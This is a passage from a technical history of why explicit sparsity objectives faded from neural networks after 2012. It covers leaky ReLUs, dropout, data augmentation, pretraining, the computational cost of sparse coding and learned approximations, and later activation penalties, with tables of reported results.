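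Researchers who moved from sigmoid units with a sparsity penalty to ReLUs without one often still got sparse activations, which may have made a penalty seem redundant. The disappearance of sparsity objectives after 2012 therefore did not mean that networks stopped having sparse activations.

Shvetsov and colleagues also tested how sparsity affects performance in newer architectures, as the experiment with 200 MNIST networks had done, using rules that force a chosen share of activations to zero. Across 79 combinations of network and sparsity level, performance was nearly flat up to about 70% zeros and then fell sharply. The limit on MNIST was higher, at 85%, but in both cases moderate sparsity did little harm to accuracy and did not clearly improve it.

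### Units without exact zeros

In Maas and colleagues' speech networks, leaky units, which output a small negative value instead of zero when their summed input is negative, did as well as ReLUs and learned slightly faster. This suggests that exact zeros were not the reason for the ReLU's success. It is only a weak test of sparsity, though, because a leak of 0.01 leaves "inactive" outputs very close to zero.

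Xu, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical Evaluation of Rectified Activations in Convolution Network*, used a much larger leak. They set out to test the common belief that ReLUs performed well because of sparsity, and trained the same convolutional networks with different units:

| Unit | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error | Plankton log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 12.45% | 42.9% | 0.773 |
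| Leaky, slope 0.01 | 12.66% | 42.05% | 0.760 |
| Leaky, slope 0.18 | 11.20% | 40.42% | 0.739 |

CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes, and the plankton images came from a competition with 121 classes. Log-loss penalizes a network for giving the correct class a low probability, so lower is better. The unit with the larger leak did better than the ReLU on all three datasets. Xu and colleagues called their findings "negative on the common belief" that sparsity was the key.

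Their datasets were small compared with ImageNet, and they called for tests on larger ones. Kaiming He and colleagues had run such a test with a 14-layer network in which each channel learned its own slope for negative sums. This lowered the top-5 error on ImageNet from 13.34% with ReLUs to 12.75%. The learned slopes were around 0.6 in the first layer and below 0.1 in the fully connected layers at the end, which therefore stayed close to ordinary ReLUs.

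A leak removes the exact zeros, and it also lets error signals pass through units that would otherwise block them. Sparsity could still have had a smaller benefit than better error signals, but these results make it hard to argue that ReLU networks owed their accuracy mainly to zeros.

*Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) reports that language models have largely moved from ReLUs to smooth relatives called GELU and SiLU, which do not naturally output zeros, and attributes the change to more stable training and better results. But in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), a language model with 1.5 billion weights reached about the same loss with ReLUs as with SiLU, and SiLU scored only slightly higher on test tasks.

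## Dropout, augmentation and labels as replacement regularizers

AlexNet's ReLUs made it trainable from random weights, but they did not stop it from overfitting, or learning accidental details of its training photographs that do not help with new ones. Krizhevsky and colleagues pointed out that each label, a choice among 1,000 categories, constrains the network by about 10 bits. The 1.2 million labels therefore provided about 12 million bits to set 60 million weights. Erhan and colleagues had credited pretraining with restraining networks that are too large for their labels. The AlexNet team used dropout and data augmentation instead.

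### How dropout works

The full account of the method is Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*. They started from the observation that hidden units in an ordinary network learn to fix one another's mistakes. Such arrangements, which they called co-adaptations, can fit the training examples very well and then fail on new ones. Dropout makes every unit's partners unreliable, so each unit has to learn something useful on its own:

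1. For each training example, keep each hidden unit with probability p, usually 0.5, and set the outputs of the others to zero. Input units usually stay with a higher probability, such as 0.8.
2. Run the example through the thinned network that remains, and compute the loss.
3. Send the error signal back through the same thinned network, so the example does not change the weights of the missing units.
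4. Draw a new random set of units for the next example.
5. After training, use all the units, but multiply the weights on each unit's outgoing connections by p.

Step 5 keeps signals at the average size that later layers received during training. Suppose a unit receives outputs of 2 and 4 through weights of 1 and 0.5. When both inputs are present, the sum is 4. With p at 0.5, the four equally likely combinations give sums of 0, 2, 2 and 4, which average 2. After training, the halved weights of 0.5 and 0.25 also give 2.

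Dropout can thin a network with n units in 2ⁿ ways. All the thinned versions share the same weights, and the scaled network approximates the average of their predictions. Averaging separately trained networks also reduces errors, as AlexNet's contest entries showed, but each additional network must be trained. Dropout only roughly doubled the number of training steps AlexNet needed. AlexNet used dropout in its two large fully connected layers and overfitted substantially without it.

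Dropout grew partly out of unsupervised pretraining. In a separate stage without labels, denoising autoencoders added noise to their inputs and learned to reconstruct the originals. Srivastava and colleagues described dropout as extending this noise to the hidden layers and to training with labels.

Dropout sets random units to zero regardless of the input, and only during training, so these zeros are not activation sparsity in the usual sense.

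### Dropout with and without pretraining

Srivastava and colleagues compared networks on MNIST without using image-specific knowledge, such as convolution or distorted copies of the digits. Some networks started from random weights. Others were pretrained, either as the stack of RBMs that Hinton had introduced in 2006 or as a deep Boltzmann machine, which builds on such a stack but then trains all its layers together.

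| Starting weights | Dropout | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Random, sigmoid units | No | 1.60% |
| Random, sigmoid units | Yes | 1.35% |
| Random, ReLUs | Yes | 1.25% |
| Random, ReLUs, larger network with max-norm limit | Yes | 0.95% |
| Stack of RBMs | No | 1.18% |
| Stack of RBMs | Yes | 0.92% |
| Deep Boltzmann machine | No | 0.96% |
| Deep Boltzmann machine | Yes | 0.79% |

The max-norm constraint limits the length of each unit's incoming weight vector. The larger network had two hidden layers of 8,192 units and more than 65 million weights, but MNIST has only 60,000 training images.

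On MNIST, a randomly initialized network trained with dropout matched the best pretrained network trained without it (0.95% against 0.96% error). Combining pretraining and dropout reduced the error to 0.79%, the lowest reported in this setting at the time. The comparison is rough because the pretrained networks had sigmoid units and much smaller layers. It still suggests that dropout provided much of the benefit of pretraining on MNIST, though pretraining still helped.

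Pretraining mattered more in speech recognition. On the TIMIT recordings, dropout lowered the phone error rate from 23.4% to 21.8% for a six-layer network with random starting weights, and from 22.7% to 19.7% for a pretrained four-layer network. The best result with dropout alone was therefore about two points worse than the result with dropout and pretraining.

Srivastava and colleagues had worried that dropout's noise would wipe out the information in pretrained weights. It did when they fine-tuned at learning rates suited to randomly initialized networks, but smaller learning rates preserved the information. Anyone who added pretraining to a dropout network without lowering the learning rate could easily have concluded that pretraining did nothing.

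Dropout also needs a reasonable number of labels. When Srivastava and colleagues trained a large network on only 100 or 500 labeled digits, dropout did not help, because the network could memorize so few examples despite the noise. The gain grew with more digits, then shrank as overfitting became less of a problem. Dropout therefore could not replace pretraining when labels were very scarce, the same setting in which Glorot and colleagues had found that pretraining still helped ReLU networks.

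### Dropout against a sparsity penalty

In one experiment, Srivastava and colleagues directly compared dropout with an explicit sparsity objective, the KL penalty from sparse autoencoders. They trained the same ReLU network, with three hidden layers, on MNIST with different regularizers, and tuned the settings of each on held-out images.

| Regularizer | Test error |
|---|---|
| L2 penalty on weights | 1.62% |
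| L2, plus L1 late in training | 1.60% |
| L2, plus KL sparsity penalty | 1.55% |
| Max-norm limit | 1.35% |
| Dropout and L2 | 1.25% |
| Dropout and max-norm limit | 1.05% |

Adding the sparsity penalty to L2 removed 7 errors per 10,000 test images, and adding dropout removed 37. In Erhan and colleagues' MNIST experiments, results varied by about 7 to 11 errors from one random start to another, so chance could explain the gain from sparsity but not the larger gain from dropout.

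This is good evidence that dropout was the better regularizer for a network of this kind. A researcher with time to tune only one method had a clear reason to choose it. But MNIST is a small and easy dataset, and ReLUs already output many zeros, so the penalty may have had little to add. Srivastava and colleagues also did not report a network with both dropout and the KL penalty, so the experiment does not show whether adding the penalty to dropout would have helped. It also does not show how dropout would have compared with the L1 penalty that helped Jarrett and colleagues on harder images.

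Dropout also made activations sparser. Srivastava and colleagues trained two autoencoders on MNIST, each with 256 hidden ReLUs and no sparsity penalty, one with dropout and one without. The average activation was about 0.7 with dropout, compared with close to 2.0 without it, and most activations in the dropout network were at or near zero, with very few high. Both networks reconstructed test digits about equally well. Individual units in the dropout network appeared to detect strokes, edges and spots, while those in the other network did not seem to detect anything meaningful on their own.

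The result agrees with Arpit and colleagues' later finding that more noise makes a denoising autoencoder's ReLU activations sparser. A researcher who replaced a sparsity penalty with dropout may therefore have kept some of the sparsity. But the result does not show that sparsity caused dropout's gains. The test used small autoencoders rather than classifiers, and Srivastava and colleagues thought the main reason for the lower error was probably that dropout broke up co-adaptations.

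### Distorted digits and cropped photographs

Data augmentation began to replace pretraining before dropout existed. Ranzato and colleagues combined sparse pretraining with distorted images to reach 0.39% error on MNIST. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked whether such complexity was necessary. They trained fully connected tanh networks from random starting weights with ordinary backpropagation.

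Before each pass through the data, they deformed all 60,000 digits again, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. They rotated, scaled and sheared the digits, and added elastic distortions that imitate small involuntary movements of the hand. They rotated and sheared 1s and 7s less than the other digits, because a tilted 1 can look like a 7.

Cireşan and colleagues' best network had five hidden layers and 12.1 million weights, and its test error was 0.35%. They called this significantly better than the 0.39% achieved with sparse pretraining, but the difference is four images out of 10,000, too few to rank the methods. More importantly, supervised training matched sparse pretraining without convolution, ReLUs or dropout. A network with nine hidden layers also trained successfully from random weights and reached 0.44%.

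The best network took 114.5 hours to train on a graphics card that ran the forward and backward passes about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. At that ratio, training on the processor would have taken about half a year. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that faster hardware might matter more than better algorithms, though they still thought pretraining was promising for small training sets.

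AlexNet used simpler augmentation. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained it on random 224 by 224 crops of 256 by 256 photographs, with half of the crops mirrored. With about 32 crop positions in each direction and two orientations, this enlarged the training set by a factor of 2,048 (32 × 32 × 2). The examples were highly interdependent, since shifting a crop by one pixel produces almost the same image, so they helped far less than 2,048 times as many labeled photographs would have. But without them the network overfitted so much that the team would have had to make it much smaller.

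The second form of augmentation changed colors. The team measured the main ways red, green and blue values vary together across the training set, then shifted all the pixels of an image by a random amount along those directions. This imitates changes in the color and brightness of the light, and it lowered the top-1 error by more than 1 percentage point.

Both forms of augmentation added almost no training time. The main processor altered each batch of images while the graphics cards trained on the previous batch, so the team did not need to store the altered images. A pretraining stage would have used the same graphics cards that trained the classifier. Augmentation also supplies information that unlabeled images do not contain. A network trained on labeled mirror images learns that a mirrored dog is still a dog, whereas pretraining teaches it only how the pixels of an image vary.

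### Pretraining beside dropout and augmentation

By 2014, dropout, augmentation and ReLUs were standard, and it was no longer clear what pretraining would add to them. In *An Analysis of Unsupervised Pre-training in Light of Recent Advances* (2014), Paine, Khorrami and colleagues tested this on a network with three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. They pretrained it as an autoencoder, one layer at a time, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images without labels. Then they fine-tuned it on 100, 500, 1,000 or 5,000 labeled images per class, so the ratio of unlabeled to labeled images ranged from 50:1 to 1:1.

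With 50 unlabeled images per labeled one, a network with random starting weights and no regularization reached 44.3% accuracy. Each method raised it by the following number of percentage points:

| Method | Gain |
|---|---|
| Pretraining alone | 4.09 |
| Augmentation alone (shifts and mirror images) | 2.67 |
| Dropout alone | 0.59 |
| All three | 15.86 |

The separate gains from pretraining, dropout and augmentation add up to 7.35 points, and combining all three gave more than twice that. Combining pretraining with either dropout or augmentation also gave more than the sum of their separate gains. At this ratio, dropout and augmentation made pretraining more useful rather than replacing it.

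The benefit of pretraining shrank quickly as labels were added. When every image had a label, pretraining lowered accuracy by 0.67 points from a baseline of 80.2%. Paine and colleagues noted that the experimental design increasingly favored dropout and augmentation as the ratio of unlabeled to labeled images fell. The pool of unlabeled images stayed the same size, while augmentation produced more and more labeled examples.

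Another experiment in the same work gave a different result for the fully labeled case:

| Labeled images per class | Random start | Pretrained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47.01% | 55.45% | 8.44 |
| 500 | 64.76% | 68.42% | 3.66 |
| 1,000 | 73.30% | 74.06% | 0.76 |
| 5,000 | 82.73% | 83.64% | 0.91 |

In the last row, pretraining raised accuracy by 0.91 points, whereas in the first experiment it had lowered accuracy by 0.67. Paine and colleagues did not explain the discrepancy, but the likely reason is augmentation. The first experiment's baseline had none, while the second experiment repeated an earlier study of tanh networks that had shifted the training images by 5%. This would explain why accuracy from a random start was 2.5 points higher in the second experiment. Since pretraining was more beneficial with augmentation in the first experiment, even small shifts could have turned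 a slight loss into a slight gain.

The effect of pretraining changed sign again when the network had all 50,000 labels and used both dropout and fuller augmentation, with accuracy of 86.44% with pretraining and 86.70% without. These three differences are all smaller than a percentage point and have no measure of variation between runs, so pretraining probably made almost no difference when every image had a label. The best supervised networks of the time, which had more elaborate architectures, already exceeded 91%.

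Paine and colleagues then turned to STL-10, where they had 100,000 unlabeled images and trained on 1,000 labeled ones at a time. All the networks used dropout, shifts and mirror images. Some also used color augmentation, which randomly changed the hue, saturation and brightness of the training images.

| Network | Without pretraining | With pretraining | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No color augmentation | 62.01% | 65.88% | 3.87 |
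| Color augmentation | 68.51% | 70.20% | 1.69 |

On STL-10, a dataset designed to reward learning from unlabeled images, color augmentation raised accuracy by 6.5 points without using any of them. That was more than the gain from pretraining on 100,000 unlabeled images. The supervised network with color augmentation also beat the 60.1% that Coates and Ng had reached with several layers of unsupervised features. Pretraining still helped when combined with color augmentation, but its benefit fell by more than half.

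The pretraining loss in these experiments was the squared reconstruction error, with no sparsity penalty, so the results cannot show whether a penalty would have made pretraining better or worse. Paine and colleagues kept their autoencoder from learning trivial features by fixing all the biases in its convolutional layers at zero. If anything, this worked against sparse activations, although the ReLUs still output zeros.

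### Labeled photographs as pretraining data

The case for learning from unlabeled data remained strongest when labeled data was scarce. In 2011, unsupervised methods won two competitions on transfer learning, which means using what a model has learned from one set of data to do better on another task (Bengio, 2013, *Deep Learning of Representations*). Layer-by-layer pretraining won the first, and spike-and-slab sparse coding won the second. In the latter, each pattern has a switch that turns it on or off and a separate value for its strength.

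AlexNet created an alternative because its early layers learned general features, such as edges, textures and colors, from labeled photographs, and other researchers could reuse them. In 2013, DeCAF used the upper-layer activations of a network trained on ImageNet labels as features for other image recognition tasks and trained only a simple classifier on top. R-CNN, which finds and names the objects in a photograph, started with such a network and fine-tuned it on a much smaller set of images with marked objects.

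Networks were still pretrained and then fine-tuned. But the large pretraining dataset now had labels, so networks learned the differences between kinds of object, not just the main ways images vary.

There had been earlier signs that labels could act as a regularizer. In their review, Bengio and colleagues describe supervised layer-by-layer pretraining, in which each new layer learns to predict the labels directly. In 2007 this helped less than unsupervised pretraining, but a later version for speech recognition did better. A variant of AlexNet pretrained with labels was another sign, though an ambiguous one.

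Supervised transfer weakened the case for sparse coding as well as for unsupervised pretraining. In Coates and Ng's tests, sparse codes had their clearest advantage when labels were few, on Caltech-101 and STL-10. Both datasets contain everyday photographs, which ImageNet features suit well. A researcher with 30 labeled images per class could now use features trained on more than a million labeled images, and had less reason to learn a dictionary.

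This substitute required a large labeled dataset similar to the task. ImageNet could not help with Glorot and colleagues' restaurant reviews, for example, because features learned from it describe photographs. Written text had no equally large and general labeled dataset.

### Reconstruction objectives in large supervised networks

A few researchers kept an unsupervised objective but moved it into supervised training. Zhang, Lee and Lee (2016), in *Augmenting Supervised Neural Networks with Unsupervised Objectives for Large-scale Image Classification*, did this with VGGNet, a 16-layer successor to AlexNet. Their loss for each image was

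C(x, y) + λU(x)

where C is the usual classification loss for image x with label y, U is a reconstruction error and λ sets its weight. To compute U, they attached a decoder that mirrors the network's convolutional layers and rebuilds the image from their final output. In some versions the decoder also has to rebuild the activations of the layers in between. They trained the combined network in stages:

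1. Start from a VGGNet already trained on ImageNet labels.
2. Keep its weights fixed and train the decoder.
3. Train both parts together on the combined loss, at a lower learning rate.

In the second stage, Zhang and colleagues gave the decoder the position of the largest value in each pooling region, which max pooling discards. The decoder could then rebuild images well even from high layers. They concluded that the supervised network had preserved nearly all the information in the image apart from such local details. Bengio's group had argued in 2007 that unsupervised training helps partly by preserving information about the input. If training with labels already preserves most of that information, unsupervised training has less to add in this way.

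The third stage improved VGGNet's accuracy on the ImageNet validation images by what Zhang and colleagues called a noticeable margin, even with random crops, resizing and mirror images. They believed they were the first to show that an unsupervised objective could help a deep convolutional network on a dataset of this size. Their result is evidence against the view that labels on the scale of ImageNet leave nothing for unsupervised learning to add. However, the gain came from reconstruction during fine-tuning, after the network had learned from labels, and not from unsupervised pretraining.

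Zhang and colleagues did not include a sparsity penalty in their loss either. They noted that sparsity had been the main restriction on autoencoders in earlier work on learning features without labels. Discussing the ladder network, an earlier design that combined a classifier with a denoising autoencoder, they pointed out that labels can restrict the autoencoder instead when a network learns both to classify and to reconstruct. Researchers who still wanted a reconstruction objective could therefore leave out the sparsity penalty that had often come with it.

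### Contemporary judgments of pretraining

The review by Bengio and colleagues reported that researchers could train very deep networks on labels alone if they had enough labeled data, good starting weights and a suitable type of unit. Layer-by-layer pretraining then brought little or no improvement, provided the supervised training ran long enough. Bengio and colleagues took this as support for the idea that pretraining acts as a prior, a built-in preference for some solutions over others, which matters less when labels are plentiful. Erhan and colleagues' ten million distorted digits are an exception, because pretraining still helped there.

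The reviewers were less sure which of the new methods deserved the credit. They listed about ten ingredients in AlexNet's success, including fast training on graphics cards, labels, augmentation, ReLUs and dropout, and hoped that later work would identify the most important ones. They also wondered why nobody had discovered earlier that supervised training could work so well. Their verdict was about pretraining, and they still included sparsity among the general assumptions that help a network learn good features.

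In 2016, Zhang and colleagues described supervised training without pretraining as the dominant approach. One reason they gave has little to do with overfitting. Unsupervised layer-by-layer methods limited network design because each layer had to fit the method's assumptions. Supervised training allowed newer designs, such as residual networks, in which some connections skip over layers. Batch normalization had also made deep networks easier to train.

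Pretraining without labels became mainstream again a few years later with language models such as BERT and GPT, which learn by predicting missing or upcoming words. Their training losses included no sparsity penalty.

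## The cost of computing sparse codes

Sparse coding took far more computing time than dropout or data augmentation, because it solves a separate minimization problem for every patch of every image. That could explain why researchers abandoned sparse coding, but it explains less well the decline of simpler explicit sparsity penalties, which networks can use without solving a separate problem for each patch.

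### The iterative method

Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, describe a popular way to find a sparse code, the iterative shrinkage and thresholding algorithm (ISTA). It starts with a code z of all zeros and repeats four steps:

1. Compute the reconstruction error, x − Dz.
2. Project the error back onto the dictionary by multiplying it by Dᵀ. This gives one number per pattern, which measures how well the pattern matches the unexplained part of the input.
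3. Divide these numbers by a constant L and add them to the code.
4. Shrink every coefficient toward zero by λ/L, and set it to zero if it would change sign.

The constant L keeps the steps small enough not to overshoot. It must be at least the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, which is the most that multiplying by DᵀD can stretch a code.

The earlier example used the input (2, 1), λ = 0.5 and the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1)/√5, so L can be 2. In the first pass, the whole input is unexplained, and its dot products with the patterns are 2, 1 and 2.236. Halving these and subtracting 0.25 gives the first row below.

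| Passes | Code |
|---|---|
| 1 | (0.750, 0.250, 0.868) |
| 2 | (0.737, 0.181, 0.911) |
| 9 | (0.494, 0, 1.210) |
| 29 | (0, 0, 1.715) |
| Many | (0, 0, 1.736) |

The code after one pass is exactly half of the soft threshold's code for the same input, (1.5, 0.5, 1.736). Coates and Ng's soft threshold is therefore ISTA stopped after one pass, apart from the scale. The patterns compete in the later passes. Convergence is slow here because the pattern (1, 0) overlaps heavily with the third pattern, which only gradually takes over the share of the input assigned to (1, 0).

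### Counting operations

A common setup in image recognition used 1,024 patterns and a SIFT descriptor of 128 numbers for each patch. A feedforward layer multiplies the descriptor by a 1,024 × 128 matrix once. ISTA needs two products of that size per iteration, one to reconstruct the input and one to project the error back.

| Computation | Multiply-adds per patch |
|---|---|
| Feedforward pass | 131,072 |
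| One ISTA pass | 262,144 |
| 50 ISTA passes | 13,107,200 |

Fifty passes take 100 times as much computation as the feedforward layer. Fifty is realistic, since Gregor and LeCun write that even FISTA, a faster version that carries momentum from one pass to the next, may need several dozen.

A careful implementation can do less work by skipping the zeros in the sparse code. If it computes the products between all pairs of patterns in advance, each pass processes only the active coefficients. With 20 active on average, a pass takes 20,480 multiply-adds, and 50 passes take about nine times as many as the feedforward layer. But the program then has to fetch different numbers from memory for each patch, which makes each operation much slower than in a full matrix multiplication.

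Measured times were closer to the higher estimate. In *Generalized Lasso based Approximation of Sparse Coding for Visual Recognition*, Morioka and Satoh needed 3.53 seconds in MATLAB to compute sparse codes for 1,000 SIFT descriptors with 1,024 patterns. A feedforward encoder took 0.06 seconds, making it about 59 times faster. They sampled a patch at every eighth pixel of images up to 300 pixels wide, which gives up to about 1,300 patches and 4.6 seconds per image. At 4.6 seconds each, ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs would have taken about two months.

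Some of this computation was redundant. LeCun's group at the Courant Institute pointed out that a dictionary trained on separate patches contains the same edge at many positions, although sliding the dictionary across the image already covers those positions. The group developed convolutional versions of sparse coding to avoid these copies.

### Learned shortcuts

The same group had already tried to avoid the iterations by training a network to predict their result. Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun (2008), in *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition*, called their method predictive sparse decomposition. It adds a third term to the sparse coding loss:

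‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁ + ‖z − F(x)‖²

F(x) is the output of a one-layer encoder with tanh units. The extra term pulls the code and the encoder's prediction toward each other. During training, the method still searches for the best code for each patch, starting from the prediction, and then updates the dictionary and encoder. After training, the encoder alone produces the code in one pass.

On Caltech-101, the encoder was more than 100 times faster than an exact solver, and more than 800 times faster at the sparsity level that gave the best accuracy. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues also reported better recognition with the encoder's codes than with exact ones, even though its predictions were crude. On patches of natural photographs, the difference between predicted and exact codes had about half as much energy as the exact codes. Recognition evidently did not depend on solving the sparse coding problem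 accurately. One possible reason is that the predicted codes were more stable, changing less than the exact ones between successive frames of a video.

In a one-layer encoder, one pattern's response cannot suppress another's, so two similar patterns both respond to the same edge. Gregor and LeCun restored some of this competition by keeping the form of ISTA but fixing the number of passes and learning the matrices and thresholds. They trained the resulting network with backpropagation to reproduce exact codes. One learned pass was as accurate as 18 passes of FISTA with 100 patterns, and as accurate as 35 passes with 400. Moreau and Bruna (2016) noted that ISTA and FISTA are generic methods that ignore the structure of the specific problem and data, which leaves room for a learned method to be faster.

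Gregor and LeCun also built a learned version of coordinate descent, a faster solver that changes one coefficient at a time. They used the resulting codes to classify MNIST digits:

| Encoder | Relative computing time | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, single pass | 1 | 1.66% |
| Learned, 10 steps | 2.10 | 1.42% |
| Ordinary coordinate descent, 10 steps | 2.10 | 1.58% |
| Ordinary coordinate descent, until it converges | 37.25 | 1.33% |

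The learned encoder with 10 steps did almost as well as the exact solver in about one eighteenth of the time. Its error was 0.09 points higher, less than the 0.1 that Gregor and LeCun considered significant on MNIST. Skipping the competition altogether raised the error by 0.33 points.

Morioka and Satoh's own shortcut, GLAS (2011), multiplies the descriptor by Dᵀ and then passes each of the 1,024 results through its own curve, made of straight segments. They fitted the curves to exact sparse codes, with a penalty that discouraged sharp bends. An extended version, GLAS+, then recalculates the coefficients of the patterns that are still active, so that overlapping patterns compete. They compared the methods using SIFT descriptors and 30 labeled images per class:

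| Method | Seconds per 1,000 descriptors | Caltech-101 accuracy | Caltech-256 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means, nearest center only | 0.06 | 63.0% | 27.4% |
| Predictive sparse decomposition | 0.06 | 70.6% | 36.3% |
| GLAS | 0.15 | 71.6% | 36.1% |
| GLAS+ | 0.23 | 72.3% | 38.2% |
| Locality-constrained linear coding | 0.25 | 69.6% | 34.0% |
| Sparse coding | 3.53 | 71.6% | 36.8% |

The times are for 1,024 patterns, while the Caltech-256 tests used 2,048. GLAS+ was about 15 times faster than sparse coding and at least as accurate. With a different descriptor, which has only 30 numbers and records the layout of shapes, the faster methods were less accurate than sparse coding. On Caltech-101, sparse coding reached 72.5%, GLAS+ 71.0% and predictive sparse decomposition 67.2%. By 2011, researchers could therefore get most of the benefit of sparse codes with much less computation, though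 not for every kind of input.

### Training on ImageNet

Feature extraction was slow on ImageNet even without an L1 solver. Lin and colleagues calculated that at one second per image, processing the training set would take about 14 days. Their system, which won the 2010 challenge, took 2 to 15 seconds per image on a single processor thread, or 27 to 208 days for the whole set. They cut this to between 6 hours and 2 days per feature set by running 120 parallel workers on 20 machines. Training all the classifiers took up to another week on 12 machines.

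Lin and colleagues noted that feature extraction in one of the best sparse coding systems could take minutes per image. Even at one minute per image, their dataset would have taken more than two years to process without parallel computing. They used locality-constrained coding partly because it avoids the slow L1 optimization that sparse coding requires.

AlexNet went through the training set about 90 times in five to six days on two graphics cards, or roughly 4 to 5 milliseconds per image per pass. The hardware was different and the 2010 system had to encode each photograph only once, so this is not a fair comparison of algorithms. But encoding once works only if the dictionary stays fixed. A network that learns all its layers together keeps changing the dictionary, so it has to recompute the codes on every pass. At one second per image, 90 passes would take 1,250 days.

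Graphics cards also helped sparse coding less than they helped other methods. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, sped up the training of restricted Boltzmann machines by 12 to 72 times. Most of that work consists of large matrix multiplications, which graphics cards do well. For sparse coding, they had to design a new parallel algorithm, and the speedup was 5 to 15 times. Even so, according to *Self-taught learning*, a thesis on learning from unlabeled data, graphics cards could cut sparse coding's training time from about three weeks to one day.

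Layer-by-layer pretraining required a separate training phase for each layer, whether or not the loss contained a sparsity term. Paine and colleagues give a clearer example of computational demands counting against sparsity in particular. They described iterative inference as a limitation of earlier pretraining based on sparse coding, and kept the pretraining but left out the sparse coding.

### Dense hardware

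Sparse activations should in principle reduce the computation a network needs, because multiplications by zero can be skipped, but computers of the time could rarely take advantage of this. In *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) wrote that irregular sparse matrices would not be worthwhile even if they cut arithmetic a hundredfold, because looking up scattered numbers in memory takes so much time. The paper was discussing sparse connections (weight sparsity), but activations with scattered zeros cause a similar lookup problem. Meanwhile, software for multiplying dense matrices kept getting faster.

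The problem is worse when zeros are only moderately common. According to *Sparse 3D convolutional neural networks* (2015), when 10% of a matrix's entries are nonzero, dense multiplication on a graphics card may be faster than methods that skip the zeros. In ReLU networks, more than 10% of activations were often nonzero. *High Performance Convolution Using Sparsity and Patterns for Inference* (2021) reports that in 30% to 50% of the convolutional layers of popular image networks, between 5% and 50% of activations were nonzero. The paper proposes algorithms that exploit the zeros.

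In 2012, making activations sparser usually did not make a network run faster. This removed one possible reason to add a sparsity penalty, but it did not make the penalty slow to compute.

### The price of a penalty on activations

An L1 penalty on a feedforward layer needs no solver. With 1,024 ReLUs, the network computes the penalty by summing their outputs, and during backpropagation it adds the constant λ to the error signal of each active unit. The layer's matrix multiplication takes 131,072 multiply-adds, so the penalty adds less than 1% to the computation. The KL penalty also adds little, since it mainly requires each unit's average activation.

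Raina and colleagues found that adding a sparsity penalty to their restricted Boltzmann machines did not significantly affect the running time. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013), Coates, Huval and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with a billion weights in a couple of days on three machines with graphics cards. They could reproduce some of the experiments from *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011), for which Google had used 16,000 processor cores for three days. So some of the largest networks of the period were trained with an explicit sparsity objective.

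Most of the remaining computation goes into choosing the penalty's strength. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues found that accuracy depended on the level of sparsity, so researchers had to tune the strength, as Tóth did for speech. Training AlexNet with five different strengths, one after another, would have taken 25 to 30 days on the two graphics cards its team used. Smaller trial runs could have shortened this, and Coates, Huval and colleagues used the same strength, 0.1, in all their experiments.

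The AlexNet team accepted comparable amounts of extra computation and tuning for other methods. Dropout doubled the number of training steps, and response normalization had four constants, which the team tuned on validation images for a 1.2-point drop in top-5 error. They could have added a sparsity penalty, with one constant and almost no extra computation, if they had expected a similar gain from it. The computation required is a good explanation for the decline of sparse coding, but it cannot explain why researchers also stopped penalizing the activations of ordinary layers.

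## Attempts after 2012 to restore sparsity objectives to supervised networks

Adding a sparsity penalty back to a network is the most direct way to test whether leaving it out reduced accuracy. Early supervised tests gave mixed results, from a gain of more than 3 percentage points to a difference that chance could explain. Several groups have since restored explicit sparsity objectives to much larger networks, but few did so to improve accuracy. Most wanted faster computation, resistance to noise or a network that people could analyze.

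A sparse network can perform as well as a dense network with the same number of weights but much worse than one that uses the same amount of computation. For example, a layer that solves a sparse coding problem uses more computation per weight because it applies the same weights many times to each input.

### Penalties that reduce activity

Activation penalties are useful in spiking neural networks, whose units send brief pulses instead of numbers. A unit that sends no pulse triggers no work in the units it connects to, so chips designed for these networks save energy whenever a unit is silent. Graphics cards in 2012 could rarely save energy this way.

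The L1 penalty charges for the total amount of activity, not for the number of active units. *Hoyer regularizer is all you need for ultra low-latency spiking neural networks* (2022) uses a different penalty:

H(u) = (‖u‖₁ / ‖u‖₂)²

Here u holds the internal values that determine whether the units of a layer fire, ‖u‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values, and ‖u‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. One hundred units at 0.05 and five units at 1 have the same L1 norm, but their Hoyer penalties are 100 and 5. When all the active units are equally strong, the penalty equals their number. Doubling every value leaves the penalty unchanged, so a network cannot lower it by shrinking its activations and enlarging the next layer's weights to compensate.

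The Hoyer penalty also shrinks unit values below ‖u‖₂²/‖u‖₁ and increases those above it. For the values 4, 1 and 1, this threshold is 18/6 = 3, so the 4 grows and the 1s shrink. An L1 penalty would shrink all three at the same rate.

*Low-Latency Activation-Regularized Sparse Neural Operators with Distillation Assistance* (2026) compares the L1 and Hoyer penalties in spiking networks for virtual sensing, which estimates physical quantities without measuring them directly. Both penalties reduced spiking. With L1, the average relative error stayed below about 1% until the penalty's strength reached 0.005, but the penalty mostly silenced one part of the network and barely affected the parts that did most of the computation. The Hoyer penalty cut spiking in those parts by more than 20%, and at a strength of 0.005 it gave less spiking and a lower error than L1.

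A disappointing result with L1 therefore doesn't rule out other activation penalties. But the researchers wanted the best tradeoff between activity and accuracy, and didn't expect the penalty to make the network more accurate.

### Sparse coding layers on ImageNet

Rigamonti and colleagues had found no advantage in sparse codes, at least when the codes were not tailored to classification. Later researchers tailored them by building sparse coding into a network as a layer that outputs a sparse code for each input. Training with labels adjusts the layer's dictionary. The training loss can be the ordinary classification loss, because the sparsity objective is part of the rule that defines the layer's output.

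Zarka, Thiry and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning*, tried this on ImageNet with a single dictionary:

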